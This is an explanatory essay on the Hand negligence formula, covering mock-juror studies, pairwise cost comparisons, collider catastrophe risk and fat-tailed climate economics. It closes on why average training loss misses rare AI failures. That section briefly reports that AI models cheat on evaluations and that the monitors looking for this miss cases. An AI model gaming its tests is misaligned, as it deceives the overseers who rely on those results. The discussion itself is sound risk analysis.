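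The effect of B probably overstates the formula's influence. When safety costs $6, a participant might think that anyone should have paid it, without comparing the cost with anything. Jaeger therefore treats the effect of B as an upper limit on how much participants balanced costs against risks.

B, P and L together never explained more than 21% of the variation in ratings. In an earlier study by Jaeger, participants' judgments depended on whether most people would have taken the precaution, not on how B compared with P × L. Other researchers have found that jurors are harsher toward defendants who knew about a serious risk, as all of these defendants did. Some participants may have thought that whoever causes a harm should pay for it, which is the principle of strict liability.

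### What the results suggest about rare, huge harms

The formula treats a 20% chance of losing $4,000 the same as a 0.2% chance of losing $400,000, because the expected loss is $800 in both cases. Going by the averages in the first experiment, participants would judge the smaller, more likely loss almost one point more harshly.

If jurors in general respond to probability but not to size, a defendant could look more careful to them by making a harm a thousand times rarer and a thousand times larger. By the formula's standard, such jurors would be too lenient toward people who create small risks of huge losses. The psychology of gambling gives this pattern some support. When offered a 45% chance of losing $6,000 or a 90% chance of losing $3,000, most people choose the first, although the expected losses are equal.

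But the evidence that jurors neglect L is weak. Only the first three experiments varied L separately from P, and only the first gave a clear null result. In the second, changing L moved the ratings by 0.75 points, and changing P moved them by 0.48. In the third, L had a significant effect once Jaeger converted the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts. The design may also have made L harder to judge than P, because nobody saw both the $4,000 barn and the $400,000 one, and a barn's price has no natural scale like a percentage's 0 to 100. In 1988 the psychologists Marylie Karlovac and John Darley asked 236 students about a man who parked a heavy construction buggy on a slope. The students generally rated him less negligent when the harm he risked was less severe, at least if he had taken few or moderate precautions.

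The stakes in Jaeger's experiments were also small, with no loss above $400,000 and no probability below 0.2%. Jaeger avoided cases involving death, expecting that participants would refuse to put a dollar value on it, and suggests that L might have a larger effect in such cases. Jaeger says future studies could consider extremes such as the tiny chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Results from losses as small as the price of a barn can't be extrapolated to that case.

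Timing could also push jurors the other way. They meet only after something has gone wrong, and research that Jaeger cites suggests that knowing the outcome affects how people judge precautions. After a disaster, a jury might harshly judge a risk that its members would have dismissed beforehand.

Lawyers can also change how large P seems. If a design raises each user's annual risk of injury by 0.1 percentage points and 100,000 people use the product, a plaintiff can describe the same risk as 100 more injuries a year. Fennell raised this problem about the surgeon's sponges, where the verdict depended on how many operations the court examined.

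Participants read undisputed numbers on a screen and did not deliberate, whereas real jurors deliberate and rarely get complete figures for B, P and L. Jaeger cites reviews showing that written and videotaped mock trials tend to produce similar patterns, and research in which the larger faction at the start of deliberations usually prevails. This evidence makes the general pattern more credible, but it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for harms of sizes that the experiments left out.

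### Punishing companies for the calculation

Some jurors may object to the balancing itself. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, whose studies Jaeger summarizes, found that mock jurors were willing to impose punitive damages (a penalty on top of compensation) on companies whose conduct was cost-justified. Carrying out a risk analysis could count against a company even if it chose the efficient option. Viscusi did not test judgments of negligence directly, but experienced trial lawyers seem to expect the same reaction. Defense lawyers are often reluctant to argue that a more dangerous product was worth the savings.

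If real jurors behave this way, a company that estimates B, P and L and writes them down can end up worse off in court than one that never made the estimates, even though the legal test is supposed to encourage people to think about risk.

The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which concerned the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. One such fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and burned more than 90% of the body of her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. As *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* recounts, Ford had argued to federal regulators that an $11-per-vehicle safety feature would cost the industry $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million in harm, using the regulators' own figure of $200,000 for a life. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. We can't tell from the verdict alone whether jurors objected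 to putting a price on a life, to calculating at all, or to leaving people unprotected as a result.

Judges who learned the formula in law school may also apply a different standard than jurors would. Jaeger argues that a judge who uses the formula to decide a case, rather than leaving it to a jury, overrides the community's idea of reasonable care, which negligence law normally adopts. Jaeger accepts that this argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the law's purpose is to minimize the total cost of accidents, since jurors' intuitions could be mistaken.

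### The objection to adding people together

Wright objects on moral as well as historical grounds. Under the summed test, it doesn't matter who puts whom at risk or for whose benefit, but most people think it matters a great deal. They would condemn someone who exposed a neighbor to a substantial risk for private profit, even if the profit exceeded the neighbor's expected loss, but praise someone who ran the same risk to rescue a stranger.

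Hand made a distinction of this kind in 1930. A deckhand had lost his foot while trying to secure a line and slow barges that were approaching a pier too fast. Hand conceded that a volunteer might not have been justified in taking that risk to protect property. But he refused to blame an employee who took it for his employer, even though the danger to the foot and the value of the barges were the same in both cases.

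If it makes no difference who bears a loss, then enough small savings can outweigh a grave injury to one person. Keating objects instead to measuring every harm on a single scale. In Keating's view, negligence law treats physical safety as especially urgent, not as something that can be exchanged for every other benefit at some rate. Keating would keep the formula as a guide to what matters but drop the economic reading, noting that federal regulation already sets a stricter standard than balancing for some grave risks.

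### Comparing people in pairs

In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, the philosopher and law professor Emad Atiq proposes keeping the comparison of B with P × L but making it between individuals. The two possible moral reasons for Hand's test are avoiding waste and giving other people's interests equal weight. Both support the formula when only two people are involved, but they can support different verdicts when there are more.

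Atiq's procedure starts by comparing the largest individual burden with the largest individual expected loss. If they differ by more than a tolerance, called E, the side with the larger stake wins. Otherwise, the procedure treats them as tied and compares the next-largest burden and expected loss. It compares the totals only if every individual comparison is a tie.

In one of Atiq's cases, a corporation can spend $1,001 to remove a 10% risk of a $10,000 loss to the only permanent resident of a town. The corporation has 100 shareholders, who would pay $10.01 each. The resident's expected loss is $1,000, a dollar less than the precaution costs, so the corporation can leave the risk in place under the summed test. The pairwise test compares each shareholder's $10.01 with the resident's $1,000 and requires the precaution.

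That verdict depends on E. If E is more than about $990, the resident and the first shareholder tie. The other shareholders' stakes of $10.01 are too small to break the tie, so the outcome depends on the totals, and the corporation can leave the risk in place. Atiq illustrates E with a value of $10,000, which would reverse the result here. He does not fix a value, but suggests that E could be larger when the total savings at stake are larger.

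Someone can also be negligent under the summed test but not under the pairwise test. Kima sells envelopes to 1,000,001 people, each of whom has a 1% risk of a paper cut that costs $1 to treat. A safer design would cost her $10,000, which she could not pass on. She fails the summed test because the buyers' expected losses add up to $10,000.01. The pairwise test compares her $10,000 with each buyer's expected loss of one cent and, if E is small enough, does not require the safer design.

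### In defense of adding

Atiq suggests that the shareholders would choose the precaution if they did not know whether they would be a shareholder or the resident. But a person with an equal chance of being any of the 101 people would expect to pay about $9.91 if the corporation took the precaution and to lose about $9.90 if it did not. Someone who cared only about expected losses, as Atiq assumes people do for simplicity, would narrowly reject the precaution.

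The gap is only a cent, so even a slight dislike of risk would reverse the choice. In the earlier example, though, 1,000 residents could each pay $1 to save one neighbor an expected $500. Someone who might be any of those 1,001 people would pay about $1 to save an expected 50 cents, and only a strong aversion to risk would justify that.

The best argument for adding up losses is probably that people who do not know which position they will occupy, or who occupy each in turn over many decisions, will on average do best under a rule that keeps the total down. The argument is weaker when the same people always bear the risk, or when one loss could exclude someone from later decisions that would have benefited them.

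Compensation can also make adding fairer. If the corporation saved its $1,001 but paid the resident for any damage, the resident would have much less to complain about. Strict liability would require that payment, but negligence law would not. New Zealand pays for many injuries from a public fund, whether or not anyone was careless. Neither arrangement can compensate a person who has died.

The pairwise test also has practical problems. In a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, Kenneth Simons imagines that a tiny percentage of car passengers have a genetic disorder that makes sudden braking fatal. Their expected losses would be so large that a manufacturer might have to take extremely costly precautions. Simons also worries about people with unusual preferences, such as very healthy people who would rather ambulances never sped. And if a court considers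 design changes one at a time, each may add only a few cents per buyer, but hundreds of them could make a car unaffordable.

Atiq replies that courts could measure burdens objectively and disregard unusual tastes, and that manufacturers might have to make only the most glaring and feasible changes. Atiq also suggests that E could grow with the total cost of accommodating extreme vulnerability, but admits that if E depends too heavily on that total, the individual comparisons lose their point. So the pairwise test will either be very demanding in cases like the braking example or give results close to the summed test, depending on the value of E, which nobody has yet specified.

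It is also unclear whether jurors reason this way. Atiq thinks the pairwise test can explain the Pinto verdict, and calculates that if a life is valued at $1 million, a customer's expected loss would have been about $17.50, against a cost of $11. The $6.50 difference would be a tie under almost any plausible E, and Ford would then win on its totals. Atiq expects that the most exposed customers faced much larger expected losses, which is plausible, but offers no estimate.

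Jaeger's first experiment is harder to explain away. It involved one farmer and one neighbor, so the summed and pairwise tests give the same result. Neither test would require Dylan to spend $100,000 to save Pat an expected $800, yet 44% of participants required it.

### Averages over people and averages over outcomes

An ordinary average loss is averaged over both the people affected and the things that might happen to them. The pairwise test removes the averaging over people but still averages over possible outcomes. It therefore sets the lone resident's stake at $1,000, although the resident will lose either $10,000 or nothing. Under a worst-case standard, the stake would be $10,000, however unlikely that loss was.

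Suppose a worst-case standard forbids exposing anyone to a possible loss of more than $5,000, and the corporation's precaution still costs $1,001. The table compares the original risk with a much rarer and larger one, assuming E is small.

| | 10% chance of losing $10,000 | One-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Summed test | $1,001 against $1,000: not required | $1,001 against $1: not required |
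| Pairwise test | $10.01 against $1,000: required | $10.01 against $1: not required |
| Worst-case limit | $10,000 is over the limit: required | $1 million is over the limit: required |

The pairwise test protects the resident from the first risk but not from the second. It can be the weakest of the three tests when a disaster would strike many people at once. If ten million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, their expected losses total $10 million. The summed test would require a factory owner to spend $5 million to remove that risk. The pairwise test would compare the owner's $5 million with one person's expected loss of $1, so the owner could leave the risk in place.

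## What happens to the formula when the loss is enormous or infinite?

In 2008, opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the accelerator, fearing it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. No court had yet ruled on whether the danger was real, so Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considered how a judge should decide such a suit. He applied the Hand formula and found that small changes in the inputs produced wildly different answers.

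### Zero or infinity

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who wrote the main analysis of the danger from black holes, concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever." Suppose nothing could make up for the loss of the Earth, so that L is infinite. If they meant that P is zero, the expected loss is zero and there is no reason to stop the collider. (Strictly, zero times infinity is undefined, but an event that cannot happen adds nothing to an expected loss.) But if P is one in a trillion, which fits their words just as well, the expected loss is infinite and no benefit could justify switching the machine on.

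An infinite L also makes it impossible to compare precautions. A safeguard that cut the risk from one in ten to one in a trillion would be extremely valuable, yet the expected loss would be infinite with or without it. Taking a precaution may also carry an infinite expected loss. Stephen Hawking said that the LHC was vital to humanity's long-term survival. If there is any chance that he was right, stopping the collider has an infinite expected loss, just as running it does, and the formula can't be used to choose between them.

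### Posner's calculation for an older collider

Posner avoided an infinite loss by assigning extinction a monetary value. Johnson reports that in *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner considered whether Congress or a regulator should shut down the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island. Some people feared that it would produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert every atomic nucleus they touched until they had consumed the planet.

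Posner estimated the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting for time. He put the risk at one in 10 million a year, or one in a million over the collider's ten-year life, which gives an expected loss of $500 million. He estimated the benefits of the research at $2.1 billion and the costs of building and operating the collider at $1.7 billion. Subtracting the expected loss from the $400 million surplus leaves a net loss of $100 million.

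Johnson then raised Posner's assumed research benefits from $250 million to $350 million a year and lowered the assumed value per life from $50,000 to $35,000, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

| | Posner | Johnson's rerun | Rerun, counting future lives as Posner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Costs | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
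| Loss if the Earth is destroyed | $500 trillion | $180 trillion | $350 trillion |
| Expected loss at one in a million | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Net result | −$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion | +$0.95 billion |

The last column corrects Johnson's $180 trillion, which seems to leave out Posner's doubling of his total to allow for future generations. The correction doesn't affect Johnson's point. Either of the two changes alone would have turned Posner's loss into a gain, and so would lowering the yearly risk from one in 10 million to one in 13 million.

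Posner's defense, which Johnson acknowledges, is that he meant his figures to favor the collider. He called the $250 million "a gross exaggeration" that he had "plucked" out of the air, and he described his price for extinction as very conservative. A project that fails under assumptions tilted in its favor would do worse under realistic ones. On this view, Johnson's $350 million is a worse guess than Posner's figure, because it raises a number that Posner already thought too high.

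That defense works only if all the inputs favor the collider, and P does not. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a calculation by three CERN physicists that put the RHIC's risk below two in a billion a year. With that limit in place of Posner's figure, the expected loss over ten years is at most $10 million, and the collider comes out at least $390 million ahead. A later analysis by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which reduces the expected loss to at most $5,000. But a review requested by Brookhaven, the RHIC's laboratory, could only exclude a risk above one in 50,000 under its most cautious assumptions, and a risk of that size would mean an expected loss of $10 billion. These are upper limits, so none of them proves Posner wrong, but they show that P could decide the case without any dispute over the value of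 a life.

### What extinction would cost

Economists usually estimate the value of a life from what people accept for taking small risks. If each of 1,000 workers demands an extra $5,000 for a job with an additional one-in-a-thousand risk of death, together they receive $5 million for one expected death. Posner knew of estimates around $5 million but used $50,000 per life, because he expected people to demand disproportionately little for very small risks, and perhaps nothing for the smallest.

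Johnson replies that a death is no less bad because it was unlikely, even if it was caused by a peach that had a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying a lethal strain of *E. coli*. Posner's adjustment also counts the smallness of the risk twice, once in P and again in L. The adjustment makes more sense if the calculation is meant to respect what people would pay, but then it includes the errors people make about small risks, which cost-benefit analysis is supposed to help them avoid.

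At $5 million a life, six billion deaths would cost $30 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million risk of them would have an expected cost of $30 billion, or 75 times the RHIC's surplus. Posner himself used higher values for other disasters. The magazine Reason reported a talk in which he put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, based on $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. That is more than his estimate for human extinction.

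None of these totals properly includes the people who would never be born. Johnson multiplies an estimated $129,000 for one year of one person's life by an assumed six billion people alive at any time, and by the five billion years until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, to get $3.87 septillion ($3.87 × 10²⁴). With an L that large, a risk of one in ten quadrillion is enough to cancel the RHIC's $400 million surplus. Johnson's total depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future the same as one today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the same lives are worth about $26 quadrillion, which is 150 million times less.

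Johnson also considers the opposite extreme, in which L is zero. American common law awards a dead person's estate nothing for the death itself. Statutes may compensate the family, but if the Earth vanished in an instant, no family would be left to grieve. This is a poor argument about value, because how much people lose by dying doesn't depend on whether anyone survives to collect damages. But it supports Johnson's conclusion that pricing extinction is an ethical exercise, which Posner had denied.

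### When the safety argument is wrong

It might seem that P, at least, is a matter for science. But scientists who calculate the risk of a disaster can give only the probability that it will happen if their argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, so that the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the scientists lowered their estimate to one in a trillion by the same method, the total would hardly change.

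This matters much less for ordinary risks. If a report puts the chance of an accident at 10%, adding one in a million makes no practical difference. It also matters little when the stakes are small, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth investigating.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the report may be too low an estimate. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if all journals received the same scrutiny as the top ones, and most retractions are for honest mistakes. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although they know that lives are at stake. The CERN physicists' strangelet calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the two-in-a-billion risk the physicists calculated.

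Flaws can also lie in the theory or in the way scientists apply it. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out a reaction in one kind of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The RHIC's safety case had a subtler flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth. Five years after the RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

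When Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC, they supposed for illustration that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster, P(X), must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume a figure that low without further argument.

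They recognize that this last probability is the weak point of their method, because nobody has much idea what it is. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the RHIC argument, they found the risk was tiny anyway. Someone who thinks a disaster would be extremely unlikely even if the argument failed can accept the formula and still be content to run the collider.

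The formula does undermine claims of extreme certainty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Multiplying even Johnson's $3.87 septillion by such a probability gives far less than a cent. But nobody can be that sure that a long argument contains no mistake. In the example above, allowing for a flaw gave a risk of about one in a million, which happens to be Posner's figure for the RHIC's ten-year life. His P may therefore be reasonable as an allowance for error, though it is much higher than the physicists' limits.

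Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a flaw might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported. That would be fair for a middling estimate, but an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall. Another is that if no argument can be perfect, no experiment could ever be safe enough. They reply that independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, if they don't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and any danger would already be evident from the charged black holes that cosmic rays create. Third, if they are both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance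 of all three failing would be one in a million. The layers share some physics, so the true figure would be higher.

They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million brings the overall probability to about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

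### Weitzman's dismal theorem

More research can reduce the chance of an error in a particular argument. Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some risks no finite amount of data is enough, a result he calls the dismal theorem.

Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. The less people have, the more they value an extra dollar. Weitzman makes the common assumption that they value it C^(−η) times as much as people do today, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, people left with a tenth of today's consumption value an extra dollar 100 times as much. The average of C^(−η) over all possible futures indicates how much consumption society should give up today to be sure of one more unit in the future.

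Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve and that economists know how wide it is. The average is then finite, because as collapses get deeper, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra dollar rises.

But economists don't know how wide the curve is. They have to estimate its width from past observations, which include few disasters, so they cannot exclude a very wide curve. When they average over all the possible widths, the bell curve becomes a Student t-distribution. The two look much alike in the middle, but the t-distribution has a fat tail. Far out, the probability of a fall of size y in the logarithm of C shrinks only as fast as 1/y^(n+k), where n is the number of observations and k represents prior knowledge. The value of an extra dollar grows as e^(ηy). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of an extra dollar is infinite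 no matter how large n and k are.

The following table shows the difference, using invented probabilities and η = 2. Each contribution is the probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: probability | Contribution | Fat tail: probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,600 | 6.25 |
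| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 8,100 | 123 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10³² | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 25,600 | 3,906 |

When the tail is fat, each further row adds more to the expected loss than all the earlier rows combined, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. The analyst can stop after a row or two if the tail is thin, because the remaining rows add almost nothing.

An obvious remedy is to cap the loss. Weitzman does this by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies. The minimum depends on λ, the value society places on avoiding that end, expressed as a multiple of consumption per person. Studies of individual lives suggest a λ of about 100, but for civilization as a whole it might be 1,000 or much more. If the chance of the catastrophe is 0.5%, a λ of 1,000 implies that society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to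 remove the risk, while a λ of 100 implies 33%. The cap makes the loss finite, but the result depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to estimate.

Two separate threats that each required 83% of society's resources would together require more than society has. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) argues more generally that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when there are several possible catastrophes, even if averting any one would be worthwhile by itself.

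### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus argues in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and fail in many uncertain situations. He develops the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) with a simpler model, in which the probability density of consumption, C, is proportional to C^k near zero. This k describes the shape of the tail and is different from Weitzman's k. In this model, the average value of an extra dollar is finite as long as η is less than k + 1. If η is 2, for example, the average is finite when k is 1.5 and infinite when k is 0.5. So a fat tail produces the dismal result only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

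Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to see how fat real tails are. Severe falls were common, especially in poor countries, but the most extreme were too rare to produce an infinite average at the level of risk aversion that Weitzman used. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about a global collapse, because the countries in the sample could still trade with or get aid from others, and they never all failed together.

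Nordhaus also thinks the theorem has implausible implications. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and the world could deflect it for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus would treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

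His most important objection for negligence law is that the theorem does not compare policies. It concerns the expected value of the future, whereas a precaution matters only for the difference it makes. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would be equally likely under every policy and would not affect the comparison, however terrible they were. The Hand formula already works this way when P means the reduction in risk.

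In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) responded to the first version of the reply by arguing that his core ideas did not depend on the particular mathematics he had chosen. Economists who model climate change typically assume that damage rises with roughly the square of the temperature increase, largely because they are used to that curve. Other curves fit the mild warming economists can observe just as well, but can imply much deeper emissions cuts. Nordhaus had objected to a standard assumption about risk aversion because it produced extreme results. Weitzman pointed out that Nordhaus used the same assumption in his own models, so the objection confirmed how fragile those models' results were.

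Nordhaus seems to be right that the infinite result comes from special assumptions. But Weitzman's more modest claim still holds, because a large finite answer that depends on an arbitrary cap is almost as hard to use as an infinite one. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case that met the theorem's conditions, but that analysts should watch for one.

### When the formula still works

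The formula can still give a moderate level of care when L is very large. In the earlier example of a firm doing a dangerous job, spending x dollars on care reduced the probability of an accident to p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−0.01x), and the best level of care was about $230 for a $10,000 loss. For larger losses, the best level is 100 × ln(L/1,000), so it grows only with the logarithm of L. It is about $2,303 for a $10 trillion loss and only about $4,971 for Johnson's $3.87 septillion. The remaining expected harm is still $100 in each case. Overestimating L by a factor of a thousand costs the firm only about $691 in additional care.

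That result depends on care being able to push the risk as low as anyone likes. Suppose instead that a risk of one in a million remains whatever the firm does, so that

p(x) = 0.000001 + 0.1 × e^(−0.01x).

The extra term is constant, so it does not affect how much harm another dollar of care would prevent. The best level of care therefore stays the same, but the remaining harm is very different.

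| Loss | Best level of care | Remaining expected harm, no floor | Remaining expected harm with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $230 | $100 | $100.01 |
| $100 million | $1,151 | $100 | $200 |
| $10 trillion | $2,303 | $100 | $10,000,100 |

For a $10 trillion loss, a firm that spends $2,303 has taken every precaution that is worth its cost. If a court looks only at precautions, the firm isn't negligent. Yet the job exposes other people to $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing only if it brings in more than that. No level of care can settle whether the firm should do the job at all. A court can consider that question within the formula by treating the decision not to act as the precaution and the lost benefits as B. The opponents of the LHC wanted a court to consider the same question.

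The floor also makes the result depend on numbers that are among the hardest to know. Whether the loss is $10 trillion or $100 trillion hardly matters without a floor, but with one, the expected harm rises in proportion to both the loss and the floor. For a $10 trillion loss, the expected harm is about $10,000 instead of about $10 million if the true floor is one in a billion rather than one in a million. The chance that a safety argument has an undetected flaw acts as such a floor. Further precautions that rely on the same argument cannot remove it, but an independent argument can lower it.

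Even rough estimates are useful when one option is much better than the other. Posner's estimates are too rough to settle whether to close a collider, because they show a net loss of $100 million after including an expected loss of $500 million. But suppose a $100,000 independent review would reduce the risk by 1%. On Posner's figures, the review would save $5 million in expectation. It would still be worthwhile even if he had overestimated the expected loss, P × L, by a factor of 40.

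Decision-makers can't avoid estimating P, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues in a discussion of risk from AI. Doing nothing is also a choice, and risk managers routinely rely on contested probabilities that experts have judged rather than measured. The objection known as Pascal's mugging is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but that reply doesn't help with the LHC, where the claimed probabilities are tiny.

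Ord and colleagues reply that some tiny risks cancel out. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known mechanism by which it would, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. But critics of the colliders did propose a mechanism, so a court would have to decide how seriously to take it.

### Judging the argument and the people who made it

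Johnson thinks courts should examine how reliable the assurances of safety are instead of trying to calculate the risk. Judges can't check the physics of black holes, but they regularly assess whether witnesses are careless or biased. Some legal rules avoid weighing costs against risks when a harm could be catastrophic. Johnson would still have the judge weigh them, but only after estimating the chance that the experts are wrong.

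The judge would consider how new the underlying theory is and how often it has changed. In 1999, physicists said that accelerators in the foreseeable future would be too weak to create black holes. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might create them if space had extra dimensions. CERN then relied on the prediction that any black holes would evaporate, but stopped after a respected expert questioned it in 2004. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 argument depended on observations of eight white dwarf stars, and they cited a single 2007 paper for five of them.

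A judge would also look for ordinary mistakes. The three CERN physicists who studied strangelets had concluded that the RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent noticed that their calculation ruled out only an early disaster, and still allowed a high chance that so long a run would destroy the Earth at some point. Brookhaven's review first described a limit of one in 5,000 on the risk of destroying the planet as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent wrote to the reviewers, they changed the limit to one in 50,000 and withdrew the judgment about what was acceptable.

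The remaining questions concern the scientists themselves. Three of the four scientists who wrote Brookhaven's review were planning experiments at the RHIC, and every major paper on the LHC's black holes had an author connected with CERN. Johnson remarks that there would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety panel of its own employees. Lawyers could question physicists under oath about whether colleagues had kept doubts to themselves. In a talk on the subject, CERN's John Ellis asked who in the audience thought that black holes would be stable, and jokingly reminded them that he was holding a laser. Johnson takes this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome, though a joke is weak evidence of that.

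CERN does badly in Johnson's preliminary assessment, but Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC and thinks a disaster was unlikely. The proposal's main strength is that it directs attention to P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed, which cost-benefit calculations usually ignore. It also suggests practical remedies. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help set acceptable limits on risk well in advance. The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that one team assess the danger neutrally while another tries to prove the experiment is unsafe, and Ord and colleagues recommend the same.

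The proposal would be hard to apply fairly. Almost all frontier research uses new theory, and the only people who understand it well usually work in the field, so most ambitious experiments would look suspicious. Johnson warns that frivolous objectors could manipulate courts that stopped every project too complicated for a judge to follow. A fair judge would have to examine the critics' arguments and motives as closely as the laboratory's. Frequent revisions may show that the theory is unstable, or that physicists found weaknesses and fixed them. If courts held every correction against a laboratory, it would have a reason not to publish its doubts, much as companies may avoid writing down risk estimates that could anger a jury.

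It would also be hard to tell whether courts were doing this well. If a judge stopped an experiment, nobody would learn whether it had been dangerous. The LHC has since run for years without harming the Earth, but as Johnson pointed out in advance, safe operation cannot rule out a small continuing risk.

Finally, even a perfect estimate of the chance of a flaw would not be enough for a decision. If there were a 1% chance that CERN's argument was seriously wrong, a judge would also have to estimate how likely a disaster would be if it were wrong, how bad the disaster would be, and how much knowledge the world would lose by leaving the collider switched off.

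## Why is average loss a poor guide against rare, irreversible mistakes?

A developer who trains a model to lower its average loss may never learn that a disaster is possible, whereas critics of the Large Hadron Collider could name the one they feared. A disaster affects the average only if it appears among the sampled cases and the loss function gives it enough weight. Even an accurate average doesn't show how often people will use the model or whether they can recover from its mistakes.

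### Failures missing from the sample

Suppose a model makes a disastrous mistake in one case in a million, and its developer tests it on 100,000 random cases. The mistake has a 90% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, the measured average loss is the same as for a model that never makes that mistake, and training on those cases does nothing directly to prevent it.

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So a developer needs about three million trials without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. A thousand such trials only support a limit of 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands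 of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times daily.

The three-million figure assumes that the tester recognizes every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests of AI models, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If a monitor misses half of all failures, the developer needs six million trials with no detected failures.

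Rare failures also provide few training examples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability μ occurs about once in every 1/μ ordinary runs. A developer who wanted 100 examples of a one-in-a-million failure would need about 100 million runs.

### Failures with little weight

Even a failure that appears in the sample may hardly affect the average. Suppose a model makes ordinary errors in 5% of cases, each with a loss of 1, and a disastrous error in one case in a million, with a loss of 100. The ordinary errors add 0.05 to the average loss, and the disaster adds 0.0001. If a change to the model cut ordinary errors from 5% to 4.98% but doubled the risk of disaster, the average loss would fall, so training would favor the change.

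The Hand formula would also favor it if a disaster were only 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, but that figure may be far too low.

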